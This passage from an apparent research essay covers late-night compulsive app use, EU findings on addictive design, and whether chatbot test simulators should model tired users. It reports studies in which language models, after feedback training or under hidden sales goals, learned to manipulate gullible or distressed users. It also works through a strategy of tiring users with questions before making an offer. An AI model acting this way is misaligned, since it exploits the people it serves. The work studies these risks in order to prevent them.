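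If cause runs in both directions, a loop could form in which one late night makes the next more likely. Thorne and colleagues expected to find such a loop among their gamblers, but gambling more on one day went with gambling less on the next, as if people had had enough. Similarly, the evening types among employees in the bedtime study procrastinated less as the week went on. Both samples were mostly ordinary gamblers and workers, so a loop might still exist among people who write about addiction on Reddit.

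### Night prompts, breaks and the European Commission

Companies mostly respond to long or late use with reminders. OpenAI began suggesting breaks to ChatGPT users during long sessions in August 2025. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a human, at least every three hours of continuous use. TikTok introduced a full-screen prompt in 2025 that interrupts the feed of users under 16 after 10 p.m. and encourages them to wind down.

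A reminder triggered by three hours of use will not reach a boy who wakes at 3 a.m. and chats for 40 minutes, but a 10 p.m. reminder will. However, many teenagers are evening types, who are wide awake at 10 p.m. and unlikely to fall asleep then even if they put the phone down.

In February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission said that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay put users into "autopilot mode" and may reduce their self-control. It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, changing the recommender system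 and introducing effective screen-time breaks, "including during the night".

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. In July the Commission made similar findings about Instagram and Facebook (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). In November it added another about TikTok, which concerns the feed repeatedly recommending similar videos. This can lead users into long runs of material about sadness, isolation or body image (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026). The findings on TikTok are preliminary,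 and the company can contest them.

Night-time use by itself is weak evidence of compulsion. TRT World quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying that TikTok is the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU. If it is also the most-used platform at 6 p.m., its midnight ranking may reflect little more than its general popularity. A better indicator would be the share of each teenager's use that falls after midnight on school nights, together with whether the teenager had meant to be asleep.

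There is little evidence that any of these measures work. The Commission considers TikTok's existing time-management tools ineffective because they are "easy to dismiss" and cause little friction. TikTok's internal documents from a Kentucky lawsuit, which NPR reported on in 2024, seem to support this view. They showed that a tool for limiting daily screen time cut teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or by 1.4%. A few teenagers who wanted help could have benefited more than the average, but most are unlikely to have benefited much.

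Stronger measures may not work reliably either. In the Reddit study, 28 people described trying to break the habit, often by deleting the app or their account, and 13 found it helpful while 15 did not. Replacing the chatbot with another activity seemed to work better. Of 19 people in the roleplay group who took up a hobby or another outlet, such as writing or drawing, 18 said it helped. However, people who succeeded may have been more likely to post about it, and people chose their own strategies.

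A company could test its own prompts by withholding them from a randomly chosen group of users. It would need to measure sleep and the use of other apps as well as time spent on its own app, because a teenager who closes TikTok at 10 p.m. may open a chatbot instead of going to sleep. It should also report results separately for users who had said beforehand that they wanted to stop earlier, since they are the people the prompts are meant to help.

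## How a simulated user could include a tired state

A chatbot company can test late-night offers on simulated users before trying them on customers. The results depend on how the simulated users behave when tired, but most current simulators don't include tiredness.

### What current simulators vary

Researchers who simulate persuasion usually give each simulated person a fixed character. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called PersuSafety, in which one language model tried to persuade another. The second model played someone who was emotionally sensitive, conflict-averse, gullible, anxious or resilient, and this profile stayed the same throughout the conversation. The model had to accept or reject each request, and the conversation ended when it accepted or after 15 turns.

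PersuArena, a newer simulator by several of the same researchers, lets resistance change during a conversation (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*). Each simulated person has a hidden reason to resist, such as a firm belief or a dislike of being pushed. The instructions make this resistance grow with pressure and repetition, and let the person end a stalled conversation. A chatbot that keeps asking therefore does worse, whereas it would do better if each refusal used up some of the person's self-control.

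The PersuArena program doesn't store a number for trust or irritation, so these changes depend on how the language model interprets the conversation, which makes the choice of model important. The researchers trained a persuader on one model and tested it on three, using 60 scenarios. It won full agreement in 52% of scenarios with the training model, 45% with another and 75% with a third. By Glöckner's conversion, the gap between 45% and 75% is a d of 0.72, more than twice the effect Dang and colleagues found after 30 to 40 minutes of hard work. Differences this large between models could easily hide the effect of a realistic tired state. The researchers haven't tested the trained persuader on people.

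In recommender simulators, "fatigue" means boredom. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On Generative Agents in Recommendation*, built Agent4Rec, in which 1,000 simulated users page through film recommendations. On each page, the language model rates the user's satisfaction and fatigue, then decides whether the user leaves, taking into account how active that user usually is. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), an overview of the field, also treats fatigue as a factor in whether people continue. A policy trained on such users would learn to avoid tiring them, because tired users leave.

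Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found that a trait that should affect only how long simulated users browse also interfered with what they seemed to like. Their remedy has the simulator check each page against the user's own standard of quality before the user browses further. Similarly, a developer who adds a tired state to make simulated users less resistant to influence might find that it also changes which films they like.

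*Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) has the closest thing to a tired state. Each simulated character starts the day with ten points of energy, loses about one an hour and regains points by resting. At three points or fewer, the program adds to the language model's prompt that the character is tired, and the character can change its plans. Characters who started the day at zero energy rested 56% longer on average, though two of the eight rested less. *Humanoid Agents* didn't test whether tired characters were easier to persuade.

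Newer simulators could include tiredness alongside the psychological factors they already model. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) keeps a record of each simulated user's emotions, intentions and beliefs from one session to the next, and *SimAI* (2026) models how psychological factors influence one another.

### Simulated customers compared with real buyers

A simulator that doesn't accurately imitate ordinary customers is a poor base for simulating tired ones. The best check of this accuracy so far is Chen's study of the Chinese matchmaking service. The study used 2,790 sales conversations between a chatbot and parents looking for a match for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

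Chen picked 374 conversations, about half with eventual buyers, and stopped each one 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the customer's messages. At each point, a language model read the customer's profile and the real conversation so far, then wrote the next reply. Another model rated both the real and simulated replies on a five-step scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4). Because both replies followed the same conversation, any difference between them came from the simulator or the labelling. In one case, the real customer wrote "Busy", while the simulated one asked how much the service cost.

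This table shows how many steps keener the simulated replies were than the real ones. Chen repeated the test on 200 conversations with a different model, and on 200 with a simulator told it could be uninterested or impatient.

| Simulator | Eventual non-buyers | Eventual buyers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 |
| Claude, told that it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

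Chen concludes from the last row that instructions can't fix the problem, since the gap between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. But even a perfect simulator would show a gap, because it has to write a reply without being told whether the customer will buy.

Suppose at some point in a conversation half of all customers ask about the price (step 3) and half say they are busy (step 0). If 60% of those who ask about the price later buy, and 20% of the others do, the real replies average 1.0 among non-buyers and 2.25 among buyers. A perfect simulator would average 1.5 for both groups. It would look too keen for non-buyers and too reluctant for buyers, much like the last row of the table.

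Weighting the groups by how many customers really bought gives an average error of 0.31 steps for the original Claude simulator and 0.02 for the one with the extra instruction. So the instruction seems to have worked better than Chen suggests, at least on average. The finding that ordinary simulators overstate interest still holds, and it also appears in the replies to sales pitches, where Chen didn't separate buyers from non-buyers.

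Chen didn't examine tiredness, but the same method could test a simulator's tired state. A company could cut off transcripts of real 1 a.m. conversations partway through, then compare each customer's actual next message with the one the simulator writes in its tired state.

### Four designs

To build a tired state, a developer has to decide what the simulator keeps track of and how that changes the chance p that a user accepts an offer. The formula below uses log-odds, because adding to them never pushes a probability below 0% or above 100%:

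ln(p / (1 − p)) = u + s

Here u is how attractive the offer is to this person when rested, and s is the effect of the person's current state.

| Design | What the simulator tracks | Effect on acceptance | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state | Nothing | s = 0 | Nothing |
| Hour of day | The time | s = g(hour) | Records of real offers and replies |
| Store of self-control | A level S, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full) | s = k × (1 − S) | Rates of loss and recovery, and the size of k |
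| Told that it is tired | A sentence in the instructions | Whatever the language model does with it | The wording |

If simulated users have no tired state, u contains all the differences between people. A gullible user's u is then higher than a resilient user's by the same amount at noon and at midnight.

The hour-of-day design adds a term g, which the developer estimates from real logs, since logs generated by language models are a poor substitute. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Screen Time and App Usage* (2025), language models wrote eight sets of phone-use records. Five fitted a human daily rhythm, and one contained over 42 hours of use in a day. Language models may themselves perform differently depending on the hour and the weekday, according to *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), so developers should run simulated days and nights at the same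 real hours.

Estimates of g from real logs can also be misleading, because they include the effect of any change in the mix of users at night. In the earlier example, where acceptance rose from 8% to 12.5% at night although nobody changed, a developer would estimate a night effect of d = 0.27. The more realistic version, based on the hours that people with depressive symptoms keep, gives about 0.08.

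The store design turns the original theory of ego depletion into a program. Effort lowers the level and rest raises it:

after a demanding message: S becomes S − c × e

after an hour of rest: S becomes S + r × (1 − S)

Here, e is the effort a message takes, c is how fast effort drains the store of self-control, r is the share of the missing self-control that returns in an hour, and k is the effect of a completely empty store. The time of day is not a variable.

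Nobody has measured c, r or k for persuasion. *Humanoid Agents* set its rates so that needs such as energy would visibly affect what its characters did. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which models tired human experts, cites experiments on momentary fatigue that might supply starting values. But those values would describe people's willingness to make an effort, which may change at a different rate from their willingness to buy.

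The last design uses a written description instead of a formula. The developer writes something like "It is 1 a.m. and you have had a long day", and the language model generates the character's behavior from that. In a variant from *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025), the model first estimates the character's fatigue on a scale from 0 to 1, using details such as age, health and the time.

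The hour-of-day and store designs also need a way to make the language model act on the number. One solution is to take the decision away from it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems*, did this for choice overload, in which people put off a decision because they have too many options. A language model rates how overwhelming a set of products is. A separate module converts the ratings into a d, using a meta-analysis of 99 experimental results, and then into a chance of acceptance:

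p = sin²(arcsin(√p₀) − d/2)

The starting chance, p₀, is 50%, so an overload of d = 0.33 lowers acceptance to about 34%. The program draws a random number to determine whether the user buys, and the language model only writes the reply. Under severe overload, simulated shoppers bought less with the module, but without it they bought as often as before or more often. A tired state could use the same kind of module, with the sign reversed so that tiredness raises acceptance if the developer believes that tired people give in more.

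*Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (2025) divides the work similarly. Equations determine how a simulated person responds to messages encouraging exercise, and a language model writes the person's descriptions of their condition, such as being unable to walk.

### Does a model told that it is tired act tired?

Direct comparisons between tired people and models told that they are tired are hard to find. The nearest evidence concerns other human limits.

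*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine language models. People could repeat 6.9 digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. Telling the models to imitate a human participant made no difference, and reminding them that people have limited memory made only a few perform more like people. On a task about who lives in which city, both instructions made GPT-5.4 less like a person. The instructions consistently made models more like people only when the task was to retell a story.

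A built-in limit worked better. The researchers let a model store only four short notes and made it answer from those alone, which brought its scores much closer to people's, especially on digits. The model still didn't always forget the same things as people. If the same approach works for tiredness, a numerical limit that the program enforces should be more reliable than a sentence in the instructions.

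In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) studied mental load by having a chatbot ask 1,648 people either easy questions about their tastes or a chain of questions that required arithmetic and memory. The chatbot then gave them a choice on an unrelated subject. People who got the harder questions reported much more mental demand (d between 0.85 and 1.08).

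In two of six choice problems, the way the chatbot presented the options seemed to matter more after the demanding questions. In one, people chose between a car and public transport, and some first read a message about the environment. The effect of that message rose from 0.23 to 0.57 on Cohen's h, which compares two percentages roughly as d compares two averages. People's preference for the status quo, tested in three of the problems, did not change significantly.

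The increases are less certain than Pilli and Nallur report. Each estimate comes from comparing two groups of about 44 people, and the published intervals are half as wide as they should be for groups of that size. With intervals of the correct width, neither increase is statistically significant (p is about 0.26 for the travel problem and 0.08 for the choice between a gamble and a sure outcome).

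Pilli and Nallur then gave the same conversations to language models. GPT-4.1, told only that it was a participant, reacted to the environmental message far more strongly than people had, though slightly less after the demanding questions (h of 1.98, down from 2.22). When they told it to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases, its results on that problem were much closer to the human ones, with h rising from 0.35 to 0.74. But it also strongly favored the status quo in an investment problem (2.77) where people had hardly done so (0.08). The newer GPT-5 matched the human changes less well than GPT-4.1 did. Since the changes in people may be due to chance, even a good match would be weak evidence that a model can imitate mental load.

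A developer who simply tells a model that it is tired also doesn't control whether it becomes easier or harder to influence. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a simulated customer who is rushing to the airport during a business call. His instructions make him dismissive and impatient, so he would be harder to sell to. Real people short of sleep have both given in and resisted, signing a false statement in one experiment and rejecting unequal offers in another.

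The state may also never change. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), language models playing users repeatedly rated their own state on four five-point scales during a conversation. All four ratings stayed at their first value in 8.2% to 82.0% of multi-turn conversations, depending on the model, so a store that relied on such ratings would often not run down.

Researchers disagree about how realistic better instructions could make a simulated user. TU Dresden (2026) describes a study that induced stress, sadness and anxiety in language models, and a researcher there says models can reproduce human emotional and cognitive patterns under controlled conditions. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models fail in situations too different from their training data. Published text contains many descriptions of tired people, but probably few records of what the same person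 bought when tired and when rested, so a model may write like a tired customer but not make the choices one would.

### An offer that pays only at night

A small effect can change what a policy learns. Suppose that rested users accept an offer 10% of the time. Each acceptance is worth 1 to the company, and each offer costs 0.12, perhaps because it annoys people. By day an offer loses 0.02 on average, so the best policy makes none. At night, the simulator raises the log-odds by 1.81 × d:

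ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(0.10 / 0.90) + 1.81d

The table uses four values of d from the multi-laboratory tests of ego depletion. It treats them as changes in willingness to buy, which is an assumption for illustration, because those experiments measured things like errors, reaction times and persistence. The last column uses the arcsine rule from Li and colleagues, with the sign reversed.

| Source of d | d | Night acceptance | Profit per 1,000 night offers | Night acceptance by the arcsine rule |
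|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 laboratories | 0.06 | 11.0% | −9.8 | 11.9% |
| 12 laboratories, errors | 0.10 | 11.8% | −2.5 | 13.2% |
| 12 laboratories, reaction times after exclusions | 0.16 | 12.9% | +9.2 | 15.3% |
| Long first task, 2025 | 0.33 | 16.8% | +48.0 | 21.9% |

An offer breaks even when 12% of users accept it, which happens at

d = [ln(0.12 / 0.88) − ln(0.10 / 0.90)] / 1.81 ≈ 0.11

Below that value, the tired state changes how often users accept offers, but the chatbot's best policy is still to make none. Above it, the best policy is to make offers only at night. The figures of 0.10 and 0.16 come from two analyses of the same experiment, so a developer's choice between them could decide whether the chatbot makes offers at night.

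The conversion rule matters just as much. At an acceptance rate of 10%, the arcsine rule gives almost twice as large a change as the other rule for the same d, and offers become worth making at a d of about 0.06. Neither rule is clearly right, because a difference in reaction times doesn't determine a difference in purchases.

The designs apply this effect to different people. An hour-of-day term makes everyone easier to sell to at night, including a nurse who has just got up. With a store of self-control, only users who have had a demanding day become easier to sell to, and the policy could profit from them at 6 p.m. as well. A developer who only tells the model that it is tired hasn't chosen an effect size d and has to measure it. An 80% chance of distinguishing 11.8% from 12.9% requires about 12,300 simulated conversations at each rate.

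If the simulator uses a d of 0.33 but real users are no easier to sell to at night, the developer will expect a profit of 48 per 1,000 night offers but lose 20 instead.

### Tiring the user first

If simulated users have a store that demanding questions drain, the chatbot can tire them itself instead of waiting for them to get tired. Suppose that an empty store has an effect of d = 0.33 and that ten demanding questions empty a full store. Each question costs the company 0.002, and an hour's rest restores half of what is missing. The table shows the profit per 1,000 users who all start the conversation rested.

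| Strategy | Simulated users with a store | Real users, if there is no store |
|---|---|---|
| Make no offer | 0 | 0 |
| Make the offer at once | −20 | −20 |
| Ask ten questions, then make the offer | +28 | −40 |
| Ask ten questions, wait an hour, then make the offer | −10 | −40 |

The policy would therefore learn to ask the questions first, at any time of day, and to make the offer before the user can rest. A reader of the transcripts might think the chatbot was taking care to understand what the customer needs. In a simulator with no state, or with only an hour-of-day term, the questions would cost money without raising acceptance, and the policy would learn to drop them.

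If real people have no such store, the strategy loses twice as much as making the offer at once. If they do have one, the strategy produces a net gain only if an empty store has an effect above about d = 0.21, because the questions raise the cost of each attempt to 0.14. The threshold for waiting until night is 0.11. The only figure in the earlier table above 0.21 came from 30 to 40 minutes of hard work, and few customers would answer a chatbot's questions for that long. Ten questions take only a few minutes, about as long as the brief tasks whose average effect was about 0.07.

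Real users can also leave. If more than about 13% closed the app after each question, the strategy would lose money even with a d of 0.33. Agent4Rec's simulated users leave when they tire, and PersuArena's become more resistant under pressure, so training a policy on either would encourage shorter conversations.

Tiring people before trying to influence them resembles the sales technique that Janssen, Fennis and colleagues described. Their food-diary experiment can't show that the technique depends on a store of self-control, because the opening questions and the request were about the same subject.

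The experiment by Pilli and Nallur avoids that problem, because the demanding questions and the later choice were about different subjects. If the increases they report are real, a chatbot can make people more sensitive to wording by making them think hard first. That still wouldn't show that a store exists. The chatbot had warned people that it would ask about some details later, so they were under cognitive load from keeping those details in mind while they chose. A follow-up could let half the participants report the details before choosing. For them, the effect should disappear immediately if load caused it, but persist if a drained store did, because the store would still be low.

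## Whether simulators should model changing self-control

The case for giving simulated users a changing level of self-control has four premises: people's resistance to influence varies enough with their state to matter, a chatbot can observe signs of that state, training for engagement or approval will teach it to use those signs, and simulated users whose resistance never changes can't reveal this. Different authors support parts of it, and some premises are much stronger than others.

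### Does resistance vary enough to matter?

In *Digital Market Manipulation*, Calo (2014) imagined an advertiser who could count how many decisions a person had made that day and reach them when they were most susceptible. A man trying not to snack might get a text from the nearest doughnut shop when his resistance was lowest.

One objection is that Calo relied on a popular book about willpower that Baumeister co-wrote in 2011, and the first large replication of ego depletion failed five years later. The clearest effect since then followed much longer tasks and was measured in key presses, not purchases.

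Calo's example doesn't depend on ego depletion, though, because a man on a diet is hungrier at some hours than at others. An effect can also be small on average but large for a few people. Suppose that 95% of users accept 10% of offers at any hour, while the other 5% accept 10% by day and 50% at night. Users as a whole then accept 12% of offers at night, a d of only 0.11 compared with the day. Sleep loss may work like this, since it made students who had earlier given quick, wrong answers to puzzles much more likely to sign a false statement. Nobody has shown that the same is true of late-night offers, so the first premise is plausible but unproven.

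### Can a chatbot tell who is tired?

A chatbot company knows what time it is and how long a conversation has lasted. Sehgal and colleagues worked out both from the ChatGPT histories that people gave them. How a person types is harder to observe, because a language model normally receives only the finished message, which shows spelling mistakes but not pauses. The model would receive information about pauses only if the company recorded keystrokes and passed them on.

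These signs are poor guides to how tired someone is. A night nurse may be wide awake at 1 a.m., and someone may keep talking because they're enjoying the conversation. Writing style may not help much either. When Sehgal and colleagues used people's language to predict who had at least moderate depressive symptoms, 34% of those the model flagged had them, compared with 25% of the whole sample, and the model missed about half of the people with such symptoms. Tiredness is probably harder to detect, since one tired evening should leave fewer traces than depression leaves in a whole chat history.

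However, users sometimes say how they feel. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether chatbots use such remarks against customers. They gave 15 language models everyday choices between two options and recorded which one each model recommended. They then secretly instructed each model to promote the other option. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model initially recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

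Of the 15 models, 12 used customers' distress or lack of money to push the hidden goal. The distressed customers said they felt anxious and couldn't think straight, a temporary state that a tired person might describe in similar words. Among the nine open-source models, a distressed message increased exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more than a matching message from a calm customer did. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever promoted the hidden option. The experiment measured what the models wrote, so it doesn't show that anxious customers would have given in.

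### Would training teach it to use the signs?

The models in that experiment had instructions to sell. The third premise is that a chatbot would learn to target people without any such instruction, because doing so earns a higher reward. The main evidence is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

The researchers trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by things like smoking, gambling or theft. Most users rated sound advice highly, but a minority, whom the researchers called gameable, gave high ratings to encouragement to give in. In each round, the researchers collected 160 conversations and trained the model to imitate the ten rated highest and avoid the ten rated lowest.

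The model learned to encourage gameable users and give the others proper advice, even when only 2% of users were gameable. Notes about each user hinted at who was gullible. Williams and colleagues then made half the users gameable and changed what distinguished them from the others.

| What set gameable users apart | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Clear hints in the first message, without notes | To encourage harmful behaviour, sooner than with notes on gullibility |
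| Faint hints in the first message, without notes | To tell the groups apart after two messages, but not reliably after one |
| Only their reactions during the conversation | To act harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |
| A favourite colour in the notes, red or blue | To target users who liked red, again sooner than with notes on gullibility |

The colour result matters most for tired users. Liking red has nothing to do with being gullible, so the model needed only a cue that correlated with higher ratings, not one that explained why some users were susceptible. The time of day could be such a cue.

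But colour identified gameable users perfectly, and the clock would not. Suppose a manipulative reply gains g with a susceptible user and loses l with anyone else. It pays on average if the share of susceptible users among those showing the sign is greater than

l / (g + l)

In the earlier calculation based on when people with depressive symptoms use ChatGPT, susceptible users accounted for 19% of daytime conversations and 27% of night-time ones. If g is three times l, the threshold is 25%, so a chatbot that knew only the time would do best to behave well by day and manipulate everyone at night, even though nobody's resistance had changed. If g is only twice l, the threshold is 33%, and knowing only the time would not make manipulation worthwhile.

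A more basic objection is that a language model played all the users, following instructions about what they liked. Williams and colleagues accept that the feedback these users gave isn't typical, but reply that a small minority of real users who give it would be enough. Each user was also equally gameable throughout, so the experiments show that a model can learn to single out certain people, but not that it can learn to pick out moments when someone is easier to influence. Training would probably work the same way for both, since a passing state that shows in the conversation is another sign the model can learn from.

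Later work suggests that safety training helps in some settings and not in others. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three settings adapted from the earlier experiments, with half the users gameable. They measured how much more harmful the replies to gameable users were than replies to the others. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 with model size), but more when giving advice as a general chatbot (0.81) and when answering political questions (0.72).

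In the therapy setting, the model read in its notes that a user was easily persuaded. In the advice setting, it had to infer this from how much the user seemed to seek approval in their message. Larger models seemed to respond to an explicit warning with caution, but they were better at noticing and exploiting subtle signs. Eshuijs and colleagues made the advice setting more like the therapy one by calling the chatbot a therapist, stating users' vulnerability and removing the differences in writing style. With these changes, larger models no longer exploited users more than smaller ones did.

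Real tiredness would mostly show through subtle signs. A developer who labels a simulated user "tired" may therefore see the chatbot act more cautiously than it would with a real person who makes spelling mistakes at 1 a.m. The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models probably have, so the pattern may not hold for them.

Companies have reasons to train chatbots this way, though they could choose not to. Williams and colleagues point out that user feedback costs companies nothing to collect and that pleasing users is good for business. Calo describes a marketing study that claimed women felt less attractive on Monday mornings and recommended selling beauty products then. Calo also cites the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who argue that firms that don't exploit customers' biases may lose out to firms that do.

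### What a simulator without states can miss

Simulators can already reveal a good deal of exploitation without modelling changes in a user's state. The users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues had fixed characters, as did the simulated customers, voters and social media users in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou trained two language models to win these audiences over, then checked their output for five kinds of harmful content, including false claims about products. In nine of the ten combinations of model and content, the model produced more of that content after training.

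A simulator whose customers are as hard to persuade at midnight as at noon can't show whether a chatbot would learn to treat the same person differently at different times, because the chatbot gains nothing by changing its tactics at night.

A finished chatbot is easier to check, because the test needs only signs of tiredness. Jiang and colleagues calculated targeting by comparing pairs of messages that differed in one sentence. The same formula works for tiredness:

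targeting = (tired, with goal − tired, without goal) − (rested, with goal − rested, without goal)

Each term is the share of replies that use what the customer said about her state to push her towards an option. Suppose that giving the chatbot a sales goal raises this share from 5% to 20% when the customer mentions a sleepless night, and from 3% to 8% when she mentions a good one. Targeting is then 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. We can calculate this without deciding how much self-control she has left. The fourth premise therefore holds for finding out what training would teach a chatbot, but not for testing an existing one.

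### Reasons to leave changing states out

The best-known mechanism, depletion of a limited store of self-control, has the weakest support. If Inzlicht is right about the older depletion experiments, there is little reason to build simulated users whose self-control drains after a few questions. A developer could base the changes on the time of day instead, but this answers the objection only if the simulator no longer includes a store of self-control.

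An invented weakness can also become a simulator artifact that a chatbot learns to exploit. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes another such artifact, simulated users who agree with a chatbot's mistakes.

A defender of modelling tiredness could answer that leaving it out assumes its effect is exactly zero, and that simulators are already unrealistic in bigger ways. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports on 451 people who did customer-service tasks that simulated users normally do. On a scale of similarity to real users, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people measured against other people. The simulators were too cooperative, and when the chatbot made a mistake they tended to change course quietly instead of complaining. But these flaws are a better argument for fixing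 simulators than for adding another uncertain feature, because simulated customers who already agree too readily would become even less realistic if tiredness made them agree more.

The composition problem is harder to answer, because night-time users may have difficulties that last much longer than a night. Among people who had used ChatGPT for at least six months, Sehgal and colleagues found that those with more depressive symptoms had more months in which over 5% of their conversations concerned mental health. A simulator that attributes the whole night-time difference to tiredness would suggest protecting everyone after midnight, but a person having a bad month would be just as vulnerable at lunchtime. Sehgal and colleagues don't make this argument, but their data fit it. Randomly timed offers could distinguish between the two explanations, so the objection is a reason to collect better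 data before building a tired state into simulators.

A realistic simulator of tired people could help someone exploit them. A scammer, for example, could practise on it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) similarly warns that a model that captures a person's emotional vulnerabilities could generate content as persuasive to that person as possible.

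El and Zou provide some evidence that such practice works on real people. Simulated customers preferred one trained model's product descriptions to those of its untrained version in 55.9% of comparisons, and real people preferred them in 56.2% (520 of 925). The share of the model's descriptions that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so most of the improvement probably came from better sales writing. The human participants said which description would make them more likely to buy, but didn't buy anything.

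A large company could learn from its own records when its customers are easiest to influence, so a simulator would add little to its power. A simulator would be more useful to people without such records. Developers could reduce the risk of misuse by publishing their test results and keeping the simulator private.

### Does wording matter more than tiredness?

If a chatbot's wording affects people much more than their own tiredness does, developers should work on the wording first. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of manipulative wording on 120 real people aged 19 to 54, recruited through academic mailing lists and professional online communities. All had used chatbots before, and about a third had a background in computer science, so they may have been warier than typical customers.

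Each person completed 12 tasks. Some of the chatbot's replies were neutral, while others appealed to authority, urgency, popular opinion or the common good. The main outcome was an index from 0 to 1 that combined compliance, trust and emotional reactions. It averaged 0.58 for appeals to authority and 0.22 for neutral replies.

That looks like a very large difference, but the reported statistics don't agree with each other. Asif and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.41, which is roughly the share of variation that the wording explains once differences between people are set aside. It can be recalculated from their F statistic of 28.41 and its degrees of freedom, 4 and 476:

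(4 × 28.41) / (4 × 28.41 + 476) ≈ 0.19

This effect is still substantial, though less than half the size reported. The index also makes it hard to tell how much more often people did what the chatbot suggested.

Asif and colleagues' experiment varied the chatbot's wording but not how tired people were or when they took part, so it can't show whether wording matters more than a person's state. They conclude that vulnerability may depend on context rather than being a fixed trait, but by context they mostly mean how the chatbot presents its message.

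In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, which Jiang and colleagues describe, chatbot advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that people would choose the worse option by five to eight. By Glöckner's conversion, that is an effect size (d) of about 0.9 to 1.1. This is larger than the effect of 30 to 40 minutes of hard work (0.33) and about as large as the effect of a night without sleep on signing a false statement (0.83). The outcomes differ too much for an exact ranking, but what the chatbot does probably matters more than ordinary tiredness.

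A proper test would randomly vary both the wording and the time of day. If manipulative wording raises compliance by ten percentage points at both 2 p.m. and 1 a.m., tiredness doesn't make the wording more effective, and a simulator without states would estimate its effect correctly. If the increase is ten points by day and 20 at night, the simulator would miss half the effect at night. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) shows that large experiments on manipulation are possible. It tested people in the United States, Britain and India on questions of policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants according to Jiang and colleagues. A project of that size could also assign people a time of day.

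### Between building states in and leaving them out

A developer could fit the simulator to hourly patterns in real data without explaining what causes them. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) takes a similar approach to engagement in general. Its simulator learned from large-scale records of user behaviour, and its predictions improved as the history used for each user grew from 10 to 150 entries. Long histories might also help distinguish people who are generally easy to influence from those who are easier to influence only at certain hours.

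The main risk is again a composition effect. The records also cover only users' responses to the offers that the old chatbot chose to make. If it made night-time offers mainly to keen customers, night will look like a good time to sell. Randomly timed offers would solve both problems, but they would expose real people to the risk that the simulator was meant to spare them.

Another option is to use a range of effect sizes, including zero. Zeng and colleagues found that more varied simulated users made a chatbot less likely to overfit to their quirks, but different effect sizes don't necessarily cancel out. In the earlier example of an offer that pays only at night, the profit per 1,000 night offers was −20 with no effect, −2.5 with a d of 0.10 and +48 with a d of 0.33. If a chatbot trains equally on all three and can't tell them apart, its average profit is 8.5, so it learns to make offers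 at night even though they lose money in two of the three cases.

The range is more useful in testing, where the developer can keep the results for each value separate and see how large the effect must be before the chatbot's behaviour becomes harmful. However, someone may treat the worst case as a prediction, or the range may leave out the true value. Each extra value also requires another full set of conversations. A thorough test would also vary the language model playing the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing that model shifted a customer-service chatbot's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

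A third option is to simulate tired users only in testing, so that the chatbot can't learn from an invented weakness. Researchers already use different simulators for training and testing. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained chatbots on one simulator and tested them with nine other models playing the user. Those chatbots did better with all nine than chatbots trained on GPT-5.5.

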